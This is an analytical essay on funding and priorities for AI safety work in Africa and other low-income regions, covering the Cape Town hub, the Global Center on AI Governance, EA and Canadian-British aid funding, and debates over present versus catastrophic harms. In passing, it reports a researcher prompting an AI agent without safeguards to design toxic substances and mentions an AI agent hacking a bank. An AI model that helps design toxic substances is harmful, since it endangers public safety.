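The UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* sets three main targets: at least six publications, training for 20 or more researchers from at least seven countries, and "tangible influence" on policy in at least two African countries. The training target is modest, since AI Safety South Africa's fellowship took ten people from eight countries in three months. But degree students would stay much longer than fellows, and more of the students will probably be African.

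The policy target could be easy or hard to meet, depending on what counts as influence. AI4D has already claimed to have influenced 11 policies in one year, by a loose standard. A better test would be whether an official in each country can name something the government changed because of the hub's work.

There is little progress to report so far. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) covers the hub's first five months. It describes the launch and one large project under way, on how AI harms women and girls. Researchers are meeting community organisations to identify types of harm, such as fake sexual images, and to build registers of them. This work could supply some of the records that Okolo said were missing. The hub's entry does not mention that any honours class, testing workshop or course for officials has begun, but five months is a short time to start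 a university course.

### The Global Center's other clients

The Global Center is a young organisation with a team of 13. Its three biggest projects are the index, an observatory on responsible AI in Africa and the hub, and all three depend on IDRC and the FCDO. More than 1,000 people registered for its free online course.

The Global Center also works for technology companies. Google commissioned it to design a training toolkit for African data protection authorities, which are among the bodies that would investigate Google. Meta's public policy team commissioned a report on how governments in Africa, the Middle East and Turkey could align their AI rules. The Global Center discloses this work. Having more clients also makes it less dependent on two governments. But if the hub ever tests a Google or Meta model, it should state the connection next to the results.

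Permanent institutions can also lose people to jobs abroad. In January 2026 Adams became executive director of a research centre at Cambridge. The Global Center's executive director, Fola Adeleke, had joined a Canadian university five months earlier. The Global Center's annual report still lists both as leaders, so they may continue to give the organisation much of their help.

### "Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety"

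The Global Center also led the 2025 paper *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. Its 25 authors include Abungu, Adan and Wiaterek, who are connected to ILINA and CASA, as well as researchers from AI4D's laboratory in Ghana and its policy hub in Senegal, and Matthew Smith of IDRC. The two funding routes therefore involve some of the same people, even though their donors have different aims.

Segun and colleagues define AI safety as a scientific field that deals with the security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks of frontier AI. They sort these risks into malicious use, malfunction and effects on society as a whole, following the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment prepared for the AI summits.

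Most of the examples are harms that people already face. Altered audio clips spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, and criminals in Ghana use deepfakes to pose as relatives and ask for mobile money. Existential risk barely appears after the definition. One heading mentions "loss of control", but the text below it covers drones, stolen weapons and extremist propaganda rather than AI that its makers cannot control.

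The examples also extend well beyond frontier AI to facial recognition cameras in Zimbabwe and electronic waste. An EA donor could cite the definition to support research on extinction, and a health ministry could cite the examples to support testing a diagnostic tool. This breadth probably made it easier for 25 people to agree on the text, but it gives a funder with limited money no guidance on what to do first.

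Some African researchers outside the EA-funded groups do worry about catastrophe. At a webinar on the paper, Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI said he had prompted an AI agent without safeguards to design toxic substances. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* quotes him as saying, "I don't think we are taking this seriously enough." Such a design is still far from a working weapon, but his concern is much closer to the agenda advertised in New Delhi than to what the panel there discussed.

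### Where the 26.8 percent comes from

Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African countries measured (26.8 percent) showed concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the first edition of the Global Center's index, which covers November 2021 to November 2023. A country counted if researchers found at least one of three things: a government framework, a government action, or work by others such as universities and charities. Only Kenya had all three.

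The paper's standard was low. The evidence for Kenya included a passage in a digital masterplan calling for a future AI strategy that would make systems safe. For Ghana, the paper cites a policy framework the government was still writing. The number of countries that could test an AI system was therefore probably well below 11.

However, the data end in November 2023, the month of the first AI safety summit, and so omit South Africa's 2024 policy framework. More than 11 countries would probably qualify today. Many African countries also have laws to build on. Segun and colleagues count 36 with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

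### The five-point plan

The paper ends with five recommendations:

- Governments should base AI rules on human rights and protect the most vulnerable people first.
- Africa should set up an AI safety institute to test local models, study regional risks and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
- Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach the public about AI and its risks.
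- An early warning system should detect deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
- The African Union should hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years, which would also bargain with technology companies.

The paper includes no cost estimate for any of this. The Cape Town hub, with 20 students and some workshops, is a small start on the institute but is far from able to evaluate frontier models.

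The early warning system is the riskiest proposal. It would monitor social media, messaging and radio in real time to help the authorities stop harmful content quickly. Yet the same paper warns that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and cites a report that Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems to delete posts. A government facing an election could use the alerts against journalists. The system's designers should decide who will receive the alerts before anyone builds it. Sending them to newsrooms and election observers would be safer than sending them to the police.

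### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

The Global Center is also a founding member of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the same evening as the roundtable. The other founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, a responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and International Innovation Corps. Its 15 members include the Masakhane African Languages Hub and the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, but also a laboratory that belongs to Cognizant, an American technology company.

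Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said the network would evaluate AI systems in the settings where people use them and take the findings to companies and governments. She called this "field building", by which she meant strengthening existing civil society groups in the Global South. EA funders use the term mainly for recruiting people into careers.

Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) gives an example of what such tests could find. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that a pregnant woman whose waters have broken may use a local phrase that translates literally as "thrown away water". An AI health adviser that translated the phrase word for word could miss an emergency.

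The network announced five projects for its first year: tests of AI in several languages, a classification of harms to women, advice on government purchasing, better evaluation methods, and a study of AI tools for health workers. The Global Center is working on the classification of harms to women, which closely resembles its project at the Cape Town hub. Sharing the work makes sense, but donors should not count the same results twice. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, one of the founders, warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate.

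The Global Center's account of the network does not name a funder. The Gates Foundation and Microsoft sent speakers, and an Indian official said his team had discussed the idea with Aneja months earlier, but neither fact shows who funds the network. Until the members publish the network's funding sources, outsiders cannot tell how long the money will last or whether a donor chose the projects.

### Comparing the two routes

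| | EA funders | Canada and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About $2 million in known grants to the main groups over several years | About $85 million over five years, mostly for other uses of AI |
| Length of support | Often one round of a programme | Usually three or four years |
| Local host | Mostly small charities, some with an American fiscal sponsor | Mostly public universities and established think tanks |
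| Choice of subject | Usually has to matter for catastrophic risk | Has to fit "responsible AI", with attention to gender and disability |
| Public record | Lists of grants and recipients' own reports | Yearly review of spending, targets and risks by the funder's staff |

The agencies' longer grants matter most for people like the organisers Araujo described, who left the field when money came late. A lecturer with a four-year contract can turn down other work and supervise a student from start to finish. But EA money arrives faster. Britain announced its partnership with IDRC in November 2023, and the hub opened 22 months later. In that time, a small group could have run two fellowships and learned from the first.

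Neither route gives the countries concerned much control over the budget. AI4D's grantees choose many of their own research questions, and its stated principles include local leadership. But its highest body is an executive committee of two senior officials, one from each agency. On the EA side, Tallinn has the final say over the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations. AI4D could improve its committee at little expense by adding members from African and Asian universities that do not receive its grants.

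The agencies account better for their money. A Kenyan journalist can look up what AI4D spent, what it promised and which risks worried its managers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list of grants does not show what recipients achieved. But the FCDO answers to British ministers and taxpayers, so the journalist can read the review but cannot vote out the ministers responsible.

The two funding routes already overlap in Cape Town, where Shock's AI initiative at the university is involved in both the hub and the Cooperative AI fellowship. *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal to donors on Manifund, says the fellowship's work would help to inform the hub's research. This could become a useful division of labour, in which private donors quickly try out courses and fellowships and the agencies pay to make the successful ones permanent.

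It also means both kinds of donor have chosen a leading university in one of Africa's richer countries. South Africa is an upper-middle-income country, so the university could not have applied under AI4D's 2021 rules. The agencies also reach much poorer places. IDRC alone pays for laboratories in Mali and Burkina Faso, where no EA-funded AI safety group is known to work.

### Donor priorities and aid cuts

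Development agencies also serve their own governments. When AI4D expanded to Asia and the Pacific, a Canadian minister said the move fit Canada's Indo-Pacific Strategy, according to IDRC's *Combatting inequality with safe, responsible AI in the Indo-Pacific region*. Canada also bars its research funders from supporting researchers with ties to certain listed organisations. The FCDO review warns that the rule could stop IDRC from funding some institutions in the region, even if their work is useful locally.

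The review warns that a sudden flow of money could overwhelm the fairly few African institutions able to manage it. IDRC was considering sending some of the money through larger intermediaries, which would help with accounting but could create the same dependence as fiscal sponsorship.

The biggest threat is that the money will stop. Britain is cutting aid from 0.5 percent of national income to 0.3 percent by 2027. Bond (2025), a network of British aid charities, reports that the FCDO's programme budget will fall from £9.3 billion in 2024/25 to £6.19 billion in 2027/28, a cut of a third. Britain provides more than four-fifths of AI4D's budget but had paid out only £6.5 million by the April 2025 review. Over £46 million was still to come, most of it in the years with the deepest cuts.

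*FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (Vota, 2026) found only one digital budget line in the FCDO's published plans, worth £70 million over three years. If AI4D comes under that line, it would take about half the money, but the FCDO has not said whether it does. The spending priorities the department published in July 2026 also omit digital development. No one has announced a cut to AI4D, but it would be easy to cut.

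A recent precedent among AI4D's partners is the American aid agency USAID, which had agreed to help pay for a computing project but dropped out when the US government dismantled the agency.

The cuts also weaken the outside checks on British aid. ICAI's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) says the watchdog, which examines British aid independently of the FCDO, has 40 percent less money for its programme from April 2026. It will probably have less time to examine a medium-sized AI programme that currently relies on self-assessment.

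Aid cuts usually come with more warning than FTX's collapse did. The University of Cape Town has until March 2029, when the current programme ends, to move the hub's courses and at least one lecturer's salary onto its own budget.

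## Whose priorities: the dispute over outside agendas

Canada, Britain and the EA funders all decide from abroad what kind of AI work to support in poorer countries. Critics say that these donors worry about the wrong dangers, that local groups learn to work on the questions their donors care about, that the money should go to basic needs, and that poor countries cannot make frontier AI safer. These objections are independent, so each needs its own answer.

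### Present harms and possible ones

The most common complaint is that AI safety neglects harms people already suffer in favour of ones that may never happen. Okolo (2025) made this complaint in *A new writing series*, which introduced a set of Brookings essays on AI safety in Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America, Oceania and the Caribbean. She wrote that the debate had dwelt on speculative existential risks and needed forums more open than the AI summits.

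Okolo wanted donors to stay, and she asked philanthropic funders to support researchers in these countries. She named ILINA and AI Safety Cape Town among the groups strengthening the field in Africa. Developers like to report how well a model does on the American bar exam, and she suggested that researchers also test models on the West African school-leaving exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam.

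A week later the contributors met online. In the transcript, Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the harshest criticism came from Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a master's student in Australia with Māori ancestry, who spoke about Oceania. He thought the AI safety movement's goals were important but said it had failed because it had become a "technological theology" that ignored present harms. As examples, he cited data centres that take up to 6 percent of a district's water and use as much energy in a year as 50,000 homes, while Tuvalu prepares to lose land to the sea.

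He gave no sources for these figures, and AI safety researchers cause neither problem. His point about attention is stronger, because a Pacific minister who goes to an AI safety summit may hear a lot about AI escaping human control and come home without a rule on how much water a data centre can use.

Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gave the best reply. Scam centres in places such as Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people. AI can clone voices and write persuasive messages for these centres, and better models will probably make the gangs more dangerous. A funder who fears advanced AI and a Thai police officer who wants to protect this year's victims could therefore both want to test how much a new model helps a scammer working in Thai. Grace Chege of ILINA similarly defined AI safety to include current risks that could grow as AI improves.

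But many present harms will not grow into catastrophes. An AI system that marks a Nigerian student's exam wrongly needs fixing, regardless of what later models can do. If donors pay only for work on harms that might become catastrophic, someone else has to pay for the rest. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance projects set roughly that limit, so the complaint is partly right about the funding, even if the risks are real.

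Whether the risks are "speculative" is harder to settle. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. But no single worry dominated. Malicious use, among the most common, came to 11 percent, and jobs to 7 percent. Someone who named malicious use may also have been thinking of an engineered pandemic. The survey is good evidence that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, but it does not show that they consider it impossible.

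In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, published by Tech Policy Press, Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa makes a more useful distinction between risks that come from what a model can do and risks that come from how institutions use it. She calls the worries about frontier models legitimate, but says that many African harms come from how institutions use models. For example, a model could pass every test in a London laboratory and still hurt patients in a clinic where nobody has the authority to overrule it, and more tests in London would not catch that problem.

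### Learning to ask the funders' questions

Oladimeji (2026), who helps run AI safety courses in Nigeria, made a different complaint on the EA Forum in *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*. He wrote that the field's main texts come from Oxford and Berkeley, its conferences are in San Francisco and London, and its assumptions also come from rich countries.

He thought this affected the models as well as the meetings, because most of the people who rate a model's answers during training are Western. As a result, a model may misunderstand how a Yoruba speaker describes mental distress. He may overstate how many raters are Western, since companies also hire them in countries such as Kenya, but those raters follow the company's instructions about what counts as a good answer.

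Donors can influence which questions a group studies without giving orders. ASH Nigeria, an AI safety hub, wants Africans to be "active shapers" of AI. Its *Young African researchers working on AI* lists ten outside programmes and websites that the hub connects to, such as MATS, BlueDot and the EA Forum. All ten began in Europe or the United States. An ambitious member who needs a stipend will naturally choose a project that the people running those programmes recognise.

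One reply is that where an idea comes from does not make it false. Much of the early science on HIV came from Paris and Maryland, but the virus was just as real in Nairobi. African researchers have also disagreed with their funders. Abungu's group publicly criticised Open Philanthropy's preference for specialists in powerful countries, even though Open Philanthropy paid for his fellowship. ILINA has since shifted its research towards advising African regulators.

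These disagreements were about where and how to reduce catastrophic risk. No EA-funded group in Africa is known to have concluded that its country should mostly ignore such risk. The groups may all sincerely think it matters, since people who do not are unlikely to start one. A funder could learn more by paying for a study of one country's AI priorities and promising to renew the grant whatever the study finds.

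Oladimeji's claim of neglect was partly out of date. He wrote that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands", but the African agenda paper alone had 25 authors. A reader pointed him to ILINA, CASA and the Cape Town hub. He had not heard of CASA, and he decided the main problem was that such groups were hard to see from outside. He leads this work in Nigeria, so a civil servant in Lusaka probably hasn't heard of CASA either.

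### Bed nets and officials' time

A comparison with bed nets illustrates the objection about basic needs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $694,000 for ILINA and CASA in 2025. At GiveWell's estimate of about $4,100 per death averted, the same money spent on bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would avert about 170 deaths.

Tallinn gives mainly to reduce risks from AI, so he would probably not have spent the money on nets. Coefficient Giving cannot make the same reply because it funds both. Its known grants for AI safety groups in these countries, made under its old name, total about $1.44 million, which could have averted roughly 350 deaths if spent on nets. The funder would have to answer that reducing the chance of a global catastrophe saves more lives on average. This may be true, but nobody can check it, and most of the people saved would live in other countries.

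A health minister would see the choice differently, because the minister cannot spend an AI safety grant on nurses and would not help any patient by refusing it. The drawback for the country is the time the work takes from its officials. Suppose a small ministry has four officials who handle everything digital, and each spends ten working days a year on AI safety meetings and travel. That is about 4.5 percent of their time, which they could otherwise spend on payment fraud or a failing hospital database.

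Abungu and colleagues concede much of this in their 2024 paper on highly capable AI, writing that poverty, conflict and weak institutions consume most of these countries' attention and resources, and that other priorities there are "endless". They still think governments should make room for the subject. The easiest way is probably to add it to work that officials already have to do. For example, an official checking an AI contract for a hospital can learn to ask about dangerous capabilities in the same afternoon.

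### Why care about highly capable AI?

The paper is also the fullest attempt to show that these countries have their own reasons to worry. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it two months before Okolo's series began. "Highly capable AI" means systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people. The argument has five steps:

1. Companies will probably build such systems within five to ten years, and the systems will be able to pursue long-term goals with little supervision.
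2. Countries that did not build them will still feel the effects.
3. Many countries in the Global South have weaknesses that would make the effects worse, such as weak institutions, recurring wars and economies that depend on cheap labour.
4. Governments there can do little within their own borders.
5. They should therefore try to influence the systems now, while companies are still developing them.

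Progress since 2024 has made the first step easier to accept. By November 2026 the prime minister of Barbados was discussing who should pay if an AI agent hacked a bank. The next two steps depend on six kinds of harm, all of which can affect a country without an AI industry.

| Harm | How it could reach a country with no AI industry | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | Foreign companies automate call centres or bring factory work home | Countries that mainly export oil or minerals have fewer such jobs to lose |
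| Worse wars | Armies and rebels buy AI weapons, smuggle them or get them from allies | Ordinary drones can already do much of the damage |
| Lasting dictatorship | Governments import tools to watch and censor their opponents | Countries with a history of repression can still become democracies |
| Manipulation | People trust a persuasive foreign chatbot | Most Africans are not online yet |
| Cultural subordination | Schools and offices adopt models trained mostly on Western data | Developers may get better at adapting models |
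| Mass death | People lose control of a system and it causes a global catastrophe | The danger is about the same in rich countries |

Lost income is the most convincing of the six for a country like the Philippines, which has a large call-centre industry. Having no AI companies makes the problem worse, because the government cannot tax their profits to help people who lose their jobs.

Sudan is an example of a country receiving weapons it could not build. Abungu and colleagues cite accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates supplied drones and other arms to the warring sides. In May 2025, drones struck Port Sudan, the government's wartime capital, for several days. This supports their claim that such weapons can come from outside, but the attackers did not need highly capable AI.

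They are less careful about dictatorship, calling it "infinitely likely" that leaders who take power after a long period of repression will feel emboldened to repress people too. Yet their own list of former dictatorships includes Uruguay and Chile, which are now democracies. They have better evidence from Uganda and Zimbabwe, where researchers have already warned about AI surveillance of journalists and activists.

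They argue that high trust in technology and low levels of education make people vulnerable to manipulation. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), 37 percent of Africans use the internet, which limits the danger for now. The danger could grow quickly if people who cannot read start talking to AI systems by phone.

The danger of mass death from AI gives Malawi no special reason to act. The paper argues that such deaths would be especially unjust in countries that had gained little from AI. It adds that many communities in the Global South value care for future generations, but cites only one example, from southern Africa. These are reasons to be angry about the risk, but they do not make it larger in Malawi or easier for Malawi to reduce.

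The fourth step is only partly true. Abungu and colleagues say that people can get around a national block with a virtual private network, and that the computers running the model may be abroad. In the Brookings webinar, Kereopa-Yorke gave the example of Australia, a rich country that had banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app from government departments, but where researchers and organisations still used the company's openly released models.

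The authors also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society. Brazil came close in July 2024, five months before they published, when its data protection authority made Meta stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the ban about two months later, after Meta agreed to changes. Malawi has much less power over Meta than Brazil does, but it can still refuse to buy an AI system for its hospitals.

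The biggest gap in the argument comes before its last step. A government that can do little at home cannot necessarily do more abroad. The paper recommends expert study groups on highly capable AI, national and regional policies specific to it, and coalitions to pressure leading companies and Western governments. A country with no AI industry could do all of these. A study group of five people might cost less than one minister's travel budget, and would be worth having even if it concluded that the country should wait. The paper gives little evidence on whether the coalitions would change anything.

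African governments can form coalitions on AI. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration in Kigali in April 2025 that proposed a $60 billion fund. But the declaration was mainly about developing AI in Africa, and the fund was for new companies and infrastructure. Governments that want more AI may not want to ask its developers to slow down.

### Can a poor country change anything?

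Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the strongest case that low-resource countries cannot control how frontier AI is developed, although he writes about middle powers such as Canada, Britain and the EU countries, which have far more influence than most of Africa. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, published in January 2026, argues that even these countries cannot control what American and Chinese companies develop. A company that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the US government for help, so Leicht thought the EU would struggle to enforce its AI Act. The EU only gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models in August 2026, so it is too early to tell if he was right.

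Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. When safety advocates ask a government to spend its influence in Washington on a global cause, officials conclude that the advocates do not care much about their country, and the advocates lose the chance to help with problems the government could solve. An earlier EA Forum post, *Middle powers in AI governance*, also warned that a proposal written by many countries may be too ambitious for the superpowers to accept.

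He wants safety advocates to stay and work on how countries use AI and protect themselves from it, for example by strengthening defences against AI-assisted crime and planning for job losses. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) likewise say that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht takes catastrophic risk seriously, but his list of useful work is fairly close to Orembo's. The lists differ mostly in scale, because Leicht is preparing for much more powerful systems.

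A Canadian reader, commenting on Oladimeji's post, asked how Leicht's article would be received in Nigeria and South Africa. Oladimeji largely agreed with the article. He said that talk of existential risk "lands poorly" with Nigerian officials, who see it as someone else's problem, but that they respond immediately to the fear that Nigerian workers and data will enrich San Francisco while Nigeria gets only the disruption. Araujo met a similar problem in Brazil, and Thigo solved it in New Delhi by using "existential" to describe threats to African knowledge and democracy.

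Oladimeji disagreed with Leicht on two points. He did not think advocates had to choose between the national interest and global safety, because an official who understands how people misuse AI can both protect Nigerians and contribute more at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency where he has a role. He also said Nigeria had an earlier problem than Canada's, since it was hardly represented where governments and companies make the rules.

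The first point is sensible, though he gave no example of an official who had done both. The second does not address Leicht's doubt that the meetings have much power over frontier AI. If Leicht is right, a Nigerian seat would not change the outcome. It could still affect narrower decisions, such as technical standards for the equipment Nigeria imports.

In a follow-up post, *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, the Canadian reader said that a highly competitive job at an American organisation had until then seemed the only way to contribute. Leicht thinks a "staggeringly high" number of able people who want to help their own countries end up in work focused on the United States. This suggests that fellowships could be useful even if they don't influence Washington. For example, ILINA could train someone to protect Kenyan banks from AI-assisted fraud, and count it as a success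 if she stayed in Nairobi.

Later in 2026 Leicht proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models. Reed, who wrote up an interview with him, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. The yearly cost would be roughly half of Nigeria's annual economic output. Poor countries could at most be junior partners in such a project, and the other partners would have little reason to give them a veto.

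The objection therefore applies strongly to grants that aim to change what American and Chinese companies build, weakly to grants that find researchers, and hardly at all to grants that protect people from existing AI systems.

### Is it real, does it come first, and who decides?

Much of this dispute continues because people confuse evidence about how dangerous AI is with evidence about what a country should prioritize. A Nigerian survey cannot show whether an AI system could help someone make a pathogen, nor can a laboratory test show what Nigeria should spend its money on.

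To find out whether a risk is real for a country, researchers need to trace how the harm would reach it. For lost jobs, they could measure how much of the country's income comes from call centres and how quickly the foreign clients are automating. For scams, they could test what a new model adds to the methods local gangs already use. For a global catastrophe, most of the evidence comes from tests of frontier models and from expert judgement, and that evidence is much the same for Ghana as for Germany. Local evidence is needed to judge how well Ghana could cope, for example with a pandemic.

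Whether a risk should come first depends on its size, the cost of reducing it, and what else the country could do with the money and staff. A government could accept that there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and still put cholera first, because it knows how to prevent cholera. Priorities also depend on what people value, so opinion surveys are useful.

The existing surveys do not clearly support either side. In June 2026 the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, South Africa, India, Indonesia and Brazil. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third put AI among their top concerns for the next five years. Lost jobs, loss of human control and misuse were among the most common fears, so people outside the AI safety movement also worry about losing control. But Nigerians were the most positive about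 AI's effect on society, and GZERO's account does not rank the fears by country.

Other surveys found similar hopes for AI but offer less evidence about views on catastrophe. Stuff describes a 2026 survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries. Many stressed AI's opportunities over its risks, and nearly 80 percent expected it to improve education. In a global study by Melbourne Business School and KPMG, 79 percent of respondents were concerned about problems such as cyberattacks, misinformation and lost jobs. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that views of these risks were similar across countries, but its list of concerns does not include AI escaping human control.

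The Conversation reports that in the South African survey, where many respondents had never heard of AI, 40 percent did not lean either way on whether AI's effect on society was good or bad. A ranking of priorities from people who have just heard of AI would not mean much.

None of these surveys shows how people in a low-resource country rank one AI risk against another. In a better survey, 2,000 Nigerians could each divide ten coins among wrong exam marks, lost jobs, scams, election lies and AI that nobody can control. Half of them would first hear a short, neutral explanation of each risk. If the two halves divided their coins very differently, the ranking from those who heard no explanation would mostly reflect which risks they had heard of.

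Translation would be difficult. *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety* describes an attempt to explain AI safety on a flyer that a 14-year-old in northern Nigeria could understand. Hausa had no words for some of the ideas. Maia Levy Daniel, who spoke about Latin America at the Brookings webinar, said that even Spanish has no perfect translation of "AI safety". A badly translated question could make a risk look unimportant because people had not understood the question.

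The African Union's AI strategy, from July 2024, is probably the nearest thing to an official African list of AI risks. In Okolo and Raji's summary, it has four groups of risks: harm to the environment, faults such as bias and poor data protection, wider problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values, including misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. None of the four covers loss of control of AI or biological weapons. Dozens of African experts contributed to the strategy, so a donor should take the omission seriously. But they may have left these risks out because few of them had studied the subject, a gap that ILINA wants to fill.

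Who has the right to set priorities is partly a moral question that no survey can settle. A government has a better claim to speak for its people than a foreign charity does, especially if they elected it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Southeast Asians are the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI. But a government that uses AI to track its opponents is unlikely to make curbing surveillance a priority, so journalists, unions and courts need a say as well.

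As with the New Delhi roundtable, the useful evidence is who chose the subject, who could refuse, and what changed afterwards. Signatures alone are a poor guide to influence. Five Latin American countries helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. Those five may have had some influence on the text and still disliked the result.

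Foreign donors can spend their own money on what worries them, as long as they do not present their priorities as the country's own choice. A Kenyan cabinet could reasonably decide that an AI catastrophe is possible but that payment fraud comes first, and still welcome an Estonian donor who wants to pay a lawyer in Nairobi to study the risk of catastrophe.
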